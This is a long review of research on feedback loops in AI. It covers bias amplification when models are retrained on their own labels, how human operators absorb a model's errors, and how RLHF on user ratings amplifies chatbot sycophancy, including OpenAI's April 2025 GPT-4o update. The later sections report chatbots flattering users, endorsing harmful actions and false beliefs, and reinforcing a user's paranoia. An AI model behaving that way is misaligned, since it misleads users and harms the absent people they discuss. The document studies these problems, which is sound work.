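In each round, the training set gains h examples with human labels and r with labels from the current model. (The paper uses other letters.) Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias can never exceed its level in the original human data by more than

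δ × (h + r) / h.

The term δ is the most that a newly trained model's outputs can differ in bias from the data it learned from. A training method with such a limit is called consistently calibrated, and the proof also requires that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. The bound is the limit of the gap rule when u is δ and k is the model's share of new labels. If 80% of new labels come from the model, the bound is 5δ, and if half do, it is 2δ. As long as people supply some fixed share of the labels, k stays below 1 and the bias can't grow without limit.

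Whether δ is small depends on how the model chooses an answer. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women in hospital clothing, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every woman a nurse. A model that samples, giving each answer as often as it occurs in the data, labels two thirds of them nurses. The sampling model makes more mistakes about individual women, but it adds no bias to the next model's training data.

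The experimental results were mostly consistent with this account. In one dataset, half the pictures showed dogs, and the model supplied 80% of new labels. The share of pictures it labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Accuracy improved over the same period because the dataset grew.

Gender labels were much less stable. For activities in which about 70% of the people in the original pictures were women, the first model labeled 90% of the people as women, so δ was about 20 points and the bound exceeded 100%. After 16 rounds, the share labeled as women was 97% when the model made most of the labels and 95% when people supplied half of them. In activities that men dominated, the labels shifted toward men.

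In text generation, how much the bias grew depended on how the model chose its words. When a language model searched for the likeliest continuation, its text became more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks, which the researchers used to measure repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, exceeding the predicted bound. When a model sampled its words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and the proof doesn't guarantee the bound if later models add more bias than that estimate.

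The bound also assumes that the model hasn't influenced the human labels. If people and the model each supply 500 of 1,000 new labels, the bound is 2δ. But if the annotators saw the model's suggestions and accepted them in 400 of their 500 cases, only 100 labels are independent, and the bound becomes 10δ. A dataset's documentation may still describe all 500 as human labels, and annotators accept suggestions often enough to make this a realistic concern.

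### Data from outside the loop

Recent theory has made the value of independent data more precise. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend Perdomo and colleagues' framework to data that a model only partly influences:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α) D(θ) + αPₜ

When a share α of the data comes from a source Pₜ that the model does not affect, the limit on k is multiplied by 1 − α, even if that source changes over time. A loop with a limit of 1.2 would have no guarantee of settling, but if 30% of its data came from outside, the limit would fall to 0.84.

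In the gap rule, outside data also reduce the tilt that operators add. When u is 2 points and k is 0.9, the gap settles at 20 points. If half of each new dataset comes from cases that the model never influenced and that contain no gap, both terms halve and the gap settles at about 1.8 points. Outside data with a gap of their own would move the model towards that gap instead.

Outside data help less when they change unpredictably. Lee and Zrnic simulated a credit model whose applicants adjust their features to get better scores. When the outside source stayed the same, using a larger share of outside data in training brought each version closer to the stable model. A larger share moved each version further away when the source changed at random every round, because one round's data were a poor guide to the next. Keeping old, clean labels therefore protects against feedback, but a hospital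 or bank still needs recent labels to follow real changes.

The choice of retraining data can affect fairness even without feedback. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, retrained models that predict weeks of severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. They used four datasets covering 496 people and compared groups by sex, age, and caregivers' education and income. Retraining only on the latest batch consistently widened the differences between groups. Training on all past data, or on a random sample of it as small as one batch, gave smaller and steadier differences, so the benefit didn't come from having more data. No operator acted on these predictions, so a real feedback loop would add its own effect to that of the data choice.

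### Operators in the mathematics

These models treat operators simply. Perdomo and colleagues' theory includes people's responses in D(θ) and assumes that the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is in use. This assumption fails when a fraud department hires new investigators or its existing ones grow tired of false alarms. The data can then change even though the model hasn't, and a loop that had settled may start moving again.

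Adam and colleagues simulate operators, but with one level of trust for every patient, which can be misleading when trust differs between groups. In the example with trust of 30% for group A and 80% for group B, a simulation that used the average of 55% would predict a false positive rate of 36% for both. The separate rates are 26% and 56%, which average 41%. Using the average conceals the gap and, when the groups are equally large, underestimates the total number of false alarms. The simulations also don't include operators who find a pattern the model missed and improve its labels.

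Sühr and colleagues come closest to measuring what operators pass on. In their knapsack experiment, people who saw suggestions worth about 72% of the best possible value submitted answers worth 89.4%, and those who saw suggestions worth 92% submitted answers worth 92.6%. A model 20 points better improved the final answers by only about 3 points, so k for model quality was roughly 0.16. Retraining on these answers would quickly erase most of a bad model's faults.

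That figure probably depends on how easy the task was to check. Participants could see the value of their own solution next to the value of the suggestion, whereas a radiologist or a content moderator has no such number. The researchers trained six models of different quality on correctly solved problems and inferred from people's responses what successive versions would do. They didn't retrain a model on participants' answers.

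Their theory allows a loop to have several stable points, so where it ends can depend on where it starts. Suppose doctors improve on any diagnostic model that is right more than 60% of the time, up to a limit of 90%, but a worse model confuses them and makes their diagnoses worse. A hospital that starts with a model that is 65% accurate will climb towards 90%, while one that starts at 55% will get steadily worse.

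Sühr and colleagues leave open whether fair stable points exist and how a company could reach them. Researchers could adapt their method to find out by showing operators several models with different gaps between groups, on cases with known answers, and measuring the gap in the operators' decisions. The slope of the operators' gap against the model's gap would estimate k, and the operators' gap when the model had none would estimate u.

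## How operators learn a model's bias

The gap rule treats the tilt that operators add, u, as their own. But people who work with a model for long enough can learn its pattern of errors, and part of their tilt then comes from earlier outputs. A fraud investigator follows a single output when they block a card because the model gave a high score to a plane ticket bought at night. After months of such scores, the investigator may suspect night-time tickets before any score appears. Hiding the score prevents the investigator from following it, but it doesn't remove the learned suspicion.

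To detect this learning, researchers need judgements that people make before they see an output or after the outputs have stopped, which many experiments on biased advice don't collect. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits for them, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted stereotypes removed or reversed the participants' initial bias. But the advice was on the screen while they chose, so the results don't show whether any of the change lasted.

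### Sad faces and a biased network

The best-known evidence that people learn a model's bias comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias shrank with practice, as the share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block of trials to 52% in the rest.

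The researchers trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. It classified 65% as more sad.

Another 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For 300 more arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer switched only 4% of the time.

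Switching shows that people followed the network, but the evidence that they learned its bias is in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same array. On average, 56.3% of these were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Practice had made people less biased when they worked alone, but more biased when they worked with the network.

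### Why the network exaggerated the bias

When the researchers trained the network on correct labels, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, so its design did not cause the exaggeration. To find out what did, they also trained it on labels with the same small bias but different amounts of noise (random error). In the table, bias is how far the share of "more sad" answers is above 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias of the trained network |
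|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, except for 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" than "happy" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, 53% of the labels are "more sad" but they are otherwise random, so the faces don't help to predict them. A network that always answers "more sad" matches 53% of the labels, while one that gives that answer at random 53% of the time matches only 50.2%. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the network towards always answering "more sad". When the labels are accurate, the faces predict them well, and the network gains little by leaning towards the more common answer. The participants' answers were between random and accurate.

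Taori and Hashimoto's hospital pictures illustrated the same problem. Operators' inconsistency can make a small shared bias worse. If fraud investigators make many random mistakes and are also slightly biased against one group, a model trained on their verdicts may be much more biased against that group.

The biased network was still slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from, at 66% compared with 63%. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time, which, combined with its accuracy, implies that it was right about roughly 81% of the sad arrays and 51% of the happy ones. Someone who learned from it could therefore become both more biased and more accurate. Glickman and Sharot note that it can be perfectly rational to learn from a system one believes to be superior.

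### Human answers and swapped labels

For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people. Fifty participants studied 100 arrays with answers from the first group, then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, a bias not significantly different from the first group's. When 50 new people worked with these human answers, their initial answers didn't change significantly. They averaged 51.5% "more sad", compared with 50.6% beforehand.

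This difference could have arisen because the network's answers were more biased and more consistent than human ones, or because people regard AI differently. To separate these explanations, the researchers told one more group that the network's answers came from a person, and another that the human answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the source disagreed | "More sad" first answers, first to last block |
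|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Human | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No significant change |

When people thought the answers came from an AI, they switched about a third of the time, whether the answers really came from an AI or from humans. How much their own bias grew depended on both the real source and the one they believed. Participants who saw human answers labeled as AI switched about as often as those who saw the network's answers, but their bias grew only about half as much. How often operators follow a model is therefore a poor measure of how much of its bias they are learning.

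### Moving dots and financial managers

Glickman and Sharot next tested whether people could learn a bias they hadn't shown at the start. They asked 120 participants to estimate what percentage of moving dots on a screen was travelling right. Each participant worked with three simple algorithms in varying order. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made noisy errors in no consistent direction. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer, so they couldn't copy it.

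With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. In a follow-up, 50 people used only this algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's own, and grew by about 1 point per block. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The noisy algorithm caused no significant bias, though its average error was as large as the biased one's, so people using the biased algorithm had learned the consistent direction of its errors.

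Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had changed participants' judgements equally, relative to the starting levels of error and bias. An organisation that asks its operators whether a model has affected them may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

In the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, only 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead of the generated images picked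 him 28% of the time before and 27% afterwards.

The images contained no information about the six people in the test, so participants had applied a general association to them. But the researchers had told participants that the images showed financial managers and then repeated their earlier question, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose or treated the images as evidence about the profession. The choices also had no consequences for anyone's career.

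### Links of a loop without a second round

In their main experiment, Glickman and Sharot trained a network on people's labels and then tested how the network influenced new people. They didn't retrain the network on the new people's answers. The experiment therefore demonstrates two links of what they call a feedback loop, from labels to model and from model to operator, but not a second round.

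The network turned a bias of 3.1 points in its labels into one of 15.3 points, a fivefold increase. The people who worked with it took on 6.4 points, or 42% of the network's bias. If both ratios stayed the same in a second round, k would be about 2, and a rough calculation suggests that a second network would classify about 82% of arrays as more sad.

The ratios probably wouldn't stay the same. A network's bias can't exceed 50 points in this task, the fivefold increase depends on noisy labels, and people might distrust a network that nearly always gave the same answer. But the calculation could also underestimate the bias, because it uses people's first answers, while most organisations would record the final ones, which the network influenced a second time. Actually running a second round would give better evidence than either argument.

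Some writers nevertheless treat the loop as established. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) asserts that biased decisions flow back into training data and that biases compound with each new model. It cites hiring experiments in which people closely mirrored the racial preferences of a moderately biased system. Those experiments support the claim that a model's output can bias people's decisions, but they don't show whether those decisions bias the next model.

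### Errors that continue after the help ends

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a model's mistakes after they stop getting its advice. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether a fictitious disease was present. A simulated AI gave correct advice about most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

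In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had AI help misclassified an average of 2.2 of the 10 affected samples, while those without it misclassified 0.7. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a second phase. The table shows the error rates on the affected samples.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI help, then alone | 35% | 18% |
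| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI help, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then AI help | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its error after they stopped using it. Working alone first did not protect them, since people who had made few errors then made many once they saw the AI's advice. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough either, as 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had detected errors in its advice.

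The bias also spread to new cases. Some samples in the unassisted phase were exactly half dark and half light, so the rule gave no answer. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI put 2.9 of 5 such samples in the category its errors favoured, compared with 2.2 for people who had always worked alone.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have needed time to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Their data fit the second explanation better. Inattention should also have caused mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to an even split, but the error rate on those stayed at about 1%.

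A later study of medical trainees by Vicente and colleagues found the same pattern. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reports that trainees who had worked with a biased AI later misclassified 26% of the affected samples when working without it, compared with 1% in the control group. They put 76% of evenly split samples in the category the AI's errors favoured, compared with 39% in the control group. On other samples, they made slightly fewer errors than the control group.

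Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that one shifted threshold could explain both the harm and the small benefit. Suppose a sample shows disease when more than 50% of its cells are dark, but a trainee learns to diagnose disease from just below 40%. The trainee now misdiagnoses samples with 40% dark cells, but finds those with 60% easier to classify because they are further from the new cut-off. A test with few cases near the old cut-off could then show an improvement.

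*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the same carry-over in an experiment with 243 people. Those who had worked with a biased AI later made errors on 24% of the affected samples, compared with 6% for those who had never had its help. A third group read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes before working with the biased AI, and later made errors on 15%.

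That rate wasn't significantly different from either of the others, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the warning helped. Another experiment, with 198 people, gave better evidence that it did. Those who read the warning made fewer errors across the assisted and unassisted phases, but the warning made no detectable difference to how they classified evenly split samples.

None of this shows that the bias lasts for long. The task in the 243-person experiment took about 13 minutes, and Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the bias lasts. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found longer-term evidence of a helpful influence when they reanalysed an experiment in which 375 people with misconceptions about psychology talked to an AI or read a textbook correction. Two months later, people whose AI dialogue had addressed their misconception still believed it less than those given a neutral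 dialogue. However, a reasoned correction may last longer than a habit picked up from repeated labels.

### From experiments to professional work

Participants in these experiments had little reason or ability to resist the model. Most were students or online workers with no experience of the task, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A radiologist can compare a model's pattern with years of earlier cases and may later see a biopsy result. But a radiologist may use the same model for years, while the participants saw it for at most a few hundred trials.

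The tissue task was also easy enough to do without help, unlike most medical uses of AI, although Vicente and Matute note that organisations also introduce AI to save time or staff. The easiness strengthens one part of the finding, because people learned the model's error even though they could plainly see the evidence against it. In a harder task, they would have less chance of noticing that the model was wrong.

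Feedback on each case might help professionals unlearn such errors, but the evidence is mixed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a diagnostic experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 221 people had AI support, some with feedback after each trial. On later cases governed by a hidden criterion, the feedback group was right 56% of the time without AI help, compared with 48% and 46% in the other two groups. But all those cases were positive, and the feedback group did worse on cases with known criteria, so its members may just have become more likely to answer "positive".

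A test outside the laboratory found no clear transfer of bias from models to people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three language models made strongly correlated errors on 568 questions, so their users could have picked up the same bias. Spiro then compared the community's forecasts from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open in both periods. The forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than the true outcomes could explain.

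This is weak evidence that no transfer occurs. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate, and Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little to gain by learning from them. In addition, Spiro measured the bias of models such as GPT-4o, which forecasters could not yet use when the second set of forecasts began in February 2023.

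The closest professional example is a single nurse practitioner at a Toronto children's hospital. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Mandy Rickard oversaw a model that judged the severity of blocked kidneys from ultrasound images. The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers observe its predictions but don't use them to guide care. Rickard still found she could anticipate them. Over three years, the share of children with the condition she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

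The research team attributes the change to her repeated exposure to the model, and the hospital considers the change beneficial. The case involves one clinician and no comparison group, so it can't rule out that growing experience or other influences reduced the referrals. The team also acknowledges that collecting and labeling data may change a clinician's judgement even if she never sees the predictions. Still, the case suggests that a silent trial may influence a clinician who sees the model's outputs.

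Learned bias also makes blind review less reliable, because hiding the model's output on one case doesn't remove the influence of earlier outputs on reviewers who have worked with it. An organisation that turns a model off for some cases to measure its effect has the same problem. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the affected samples with its help and 33% afterwards. Comparing those two rates suggests that the AI added only 4 points, but the increase was 30 points over the 7% error rate of people who had not yet worked with it. Only reviewers who have never used the model can provide that baseline, and they become harder to find as more staff use it.

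## When users' approval trains a chatbot

A chatbot's users are operators too, and some record their judgement of an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies train later versions on these ratings and on ratings from paid raters. Unlike a fraud investigator, who judges a flag about somebody else's payment, a chatbot user often judges advice about their own conduct. If people mistake agreement for quality, the next version can learn to agree with them.

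### From ratings to rewards

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe in three stages:

1. Developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers.
2. Raters, often paid contractors, compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Their choices train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
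3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the stage-one model.

The label is therefore a preference, and often no later event can show that the rater chose badly. Reward models commonly assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

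Suppose a user's prompt contains a mistake, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it in 60% of comparisons. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the reward model scores the agreeing answer about 0.41 higher. In an idealised version of the third stage, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Each unit increase in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

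| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A modest preference among raters can thus become near-constant agreement, much as a neural network exaggerated people's small bias in judging sad faces.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism, defining sycophancy as endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. The effect of training depends on the average strength of raters' preferences, not only on which answer usually wins. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine possible corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth correction to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. The average log-odds across the ten slightly favour correction, so light training makes the model agree less.

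Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correct ones, then scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples produced more sycophancy on these prompts and less on the rest. Training on human preferences can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on one topic and more sycophantic on another.

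### Why raters reward agreement and polish

Raters may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Thumbs ratings in a chatbot normally work this way.

Raters can also take an answer's style as a sign of expertise. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. Reward models and language models acting as judges then chose between answers, as did three people. The models' choices differed from the people's majority choice in about 39% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, reward models' choices differed from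 it more than half the time.

The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers used a list, human raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Lists may have made many of those answers clearer, but a reward model that learns to favor lists will also reward those that add nothing.

Users may not always want flattery. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, and the reward models were similar, whereas language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The human test used only 100 pairs for each feature, and its raters read praise of other people's opinions, which they had less reason to enjoy than praise of their own. Still, replacing human raters with a language model could make the bias toward flattery worse.

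### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

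The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. None of the release checks measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the test users liked it.

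The A/B test was weak protection against this kind of error. Its measures included thumbs ratings and users' preferences between answers, so the company judged the model partly by the same kind of approval that had helped train it. If users overvalue agreement, a more agreeable model will do better on such a test. A bank that tests a fraud model against its own investigators' verdicts has the same problem.

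OpenAI's accounts show that the behaviour changed, that the update included the new signal, and that the company overrode its testers' doubts, but not why the behaviour changed. Its "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

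OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less cautious. It said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct test of that explanation.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give expert testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for interested users. In its first statement, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. More than a year later, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) still described developers' safeguards as uneven and only partly transparent.

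In this case, users' ratings of a deployed chatbot helped train its next version. But OpenAI withdrew that version after a few days, and neither account mentions a later model trained on ratings of its answers.

### How flattering advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, provides the best experimental evidence on users. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster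 in 51% of cases. Companies have since released newer models, so current rates may differ.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the flattering version raised or lowered ratings on a seven-point scale.

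| | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more, by 6–9% in the first experiment and the live chat. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be one reason.

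People's judgements of the conflict did not differ significantly between warm and neutral replies, or between replies they were told came from a human and those they were told came from an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, but distrusting AI in general was not enough to protect them.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Criticism may therefore have caused some of the difference by making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues also measured mostly intentions, after one interaction, among English speakers in the United States. In the live chat, only the participant described the conflict, so some of the people the chatbot endorsed may have been in the right.

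### How preference could close the loop

The live-chat ratings suggest how strongly training could reward flattery. If the quality ratings follow a bell curve, the published margin of error implies that a randomly chosen flattering chat would be rated higher than a randomly chosen critical one about 59% of the time. This is close to the 60% in the earlier example, where enough training pressure turned occasional agreement into near-constant agreement. The estimate is rough because each participant saw only one version instead of choosing between two.

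The effect over several versions depends on which model each one is trained from. Suppose β is 1 and the original model agrees with 20% of users' mistakes. If developers always return to the original model and train it on fresh ratings with the same 60% preference, every new version agrees 27% of the time. If they start from the previous version, the share rises to 36% in the second round and 65% in the fifth. OpenAI starts from a base model but first trains it on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. An earlier model's habits could therefore carry over even if its weights are not reused.

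The loop would become stronger if flattery also changed what users want. People who grow more certain that they are right may rate a correction more harshly next time, which would raise the 60% preference. Cheng and colleagues found greater certainty and trust, but they did not follow the participants to a second conversation or train a model on their ratings. They think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering, but their experiments did not test this.

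Ratings from real users are consistent with part of this account. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, looking for ones that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that they often regretted. Users can give a conversation a poor rating if they notice that it harmed them, but they have no reason to do so if they don't realise that it left them with a false belief.

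These users chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same prompt. The researchers then used 360 artificial prompts, designed to elicit troubling responses, to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not reduce the troubling responses or substantially increase them. Users' approval of such responses therefore does not necessarily carry over directly into the model.

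### Loops within a conversation

A chatbot can become more agreeable during a conversation without any training or change to its weights. It generates each reply from the whole exchange so far, including any suspicion the user has expressed. If the reply supports the suspicion, the user may express it more strongly, and the stronger version becomes part of the input for the next reply.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) simulated this process with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. In 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows that a chatbot can adapt to a user's paranoia, but a language model imitating a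 paranoid person is weak evidence of how paranoid people respond.

A user can usually end such a loop by starting a new conversation, and other users never encounter it. Memory features complicate this because they carry information from one conversation to the next, though they don't change the model's weights. Retraining is slower, but it changes the model for everyone who uses it, including people who have never rated an answer. Hopkins and colleagues use "feedback loop" for a different pattern, in which users return to a chatbot because it flatters them. These return visits don't train the model, although they may change who leaves ratings.

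The short feedback loop within a conversation can feed the longer one that runs through training. Suppose a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's claims until the user believes a conspiracy theory, and the grateful user clicks thumbs-up. If the company trains on that rating, it treats a response supporting the theory as an example of a good answer.

### When flattery is unfair

Flattery is a systematic error, but bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense must also unfairly disadvantage certain people or groups. A chatbot that flattered everyone equally would give all its users worse advice without favouring any of them. Cheng and colleagues found no participant trait that significantly changed how much people preferred or trusted the flattering version, which is some evidence that its appeal is widespread.

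The people whom users talk about have a stronger case that they are treated unfairly. In a quarrel between two flatmates, the chatbot gets only the account of the one who is typing. If it sides with that person regardless of the facts, the other may miss out on an apology only because they didn't ask first. This is systematic and unreasonable, but the disadvantaged person changes from one conversation to the next, and the absent flatmate may use the same chatbot an hour later. It becomes a bias against a group if its members are regularly discussed in such conversations but seldom use the chatbot themselves, such as elderly parents whose children ask how to deal with them.

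Flattery can also pass on an existing prejudice. A landlord may ask for help with "unreliable" foreign tenants, and an agreeable chatbot may accept the description. The landlord already held the prejudice that harms the tenants, but training on approval may have made the chatbot more likely to endorse it. Unequal harm to users would also be a form of bias. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk because they may form confident beliefs on little evidence, but their simulation did not test this.

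### Whose approval counts

Ratings can produce a more familiar kind of unfairness if they come mainly from some groups, or if training favours the majority. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Raters of the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

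The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings improved by 3.4 percentage points more on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, liberals' ratings produced 5.0 points more improvement than conservatives', and white raters' produced 4.7 points more than Black raters'. The choice of raters can therefore change the model, though the effect was modest in this case. People within each group also disagreed a great deal.

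Even a perfectly representative panel would not guarantee raters equal influence. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one style of answer and 30% another, and the original model uses each style half the time. With a β of 3, training raises the majority's style to 93% of answers and leaves the minority's at 7%, even though the minority supplied 30% of the ratings. This is hard to avoid with a single default personality, which OpenAI used in 2025 for 500 million weekly users.

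Existing reward models match some groups' opinions better than others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven of them with American opinion surveys and found that the order of groups, from best matched to worst, was broadly similar across models. The closest matches were with people from the South and people with less formal education, which one would not expect if the models simply reflected a well-educated technology workforce. Some models also rewarded stereotyped answers, though the stereotypes varied between models. These results don't show where the preferences came from. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may have acquired them from ordinary text before it was trained on any ratings.

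The chatbot also limits what raters can express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which answers they preferred to everyday prompts. People's values varied widely within each country, but 21 language models answering in English nearly always expressed secular and self-expression values. The models' answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

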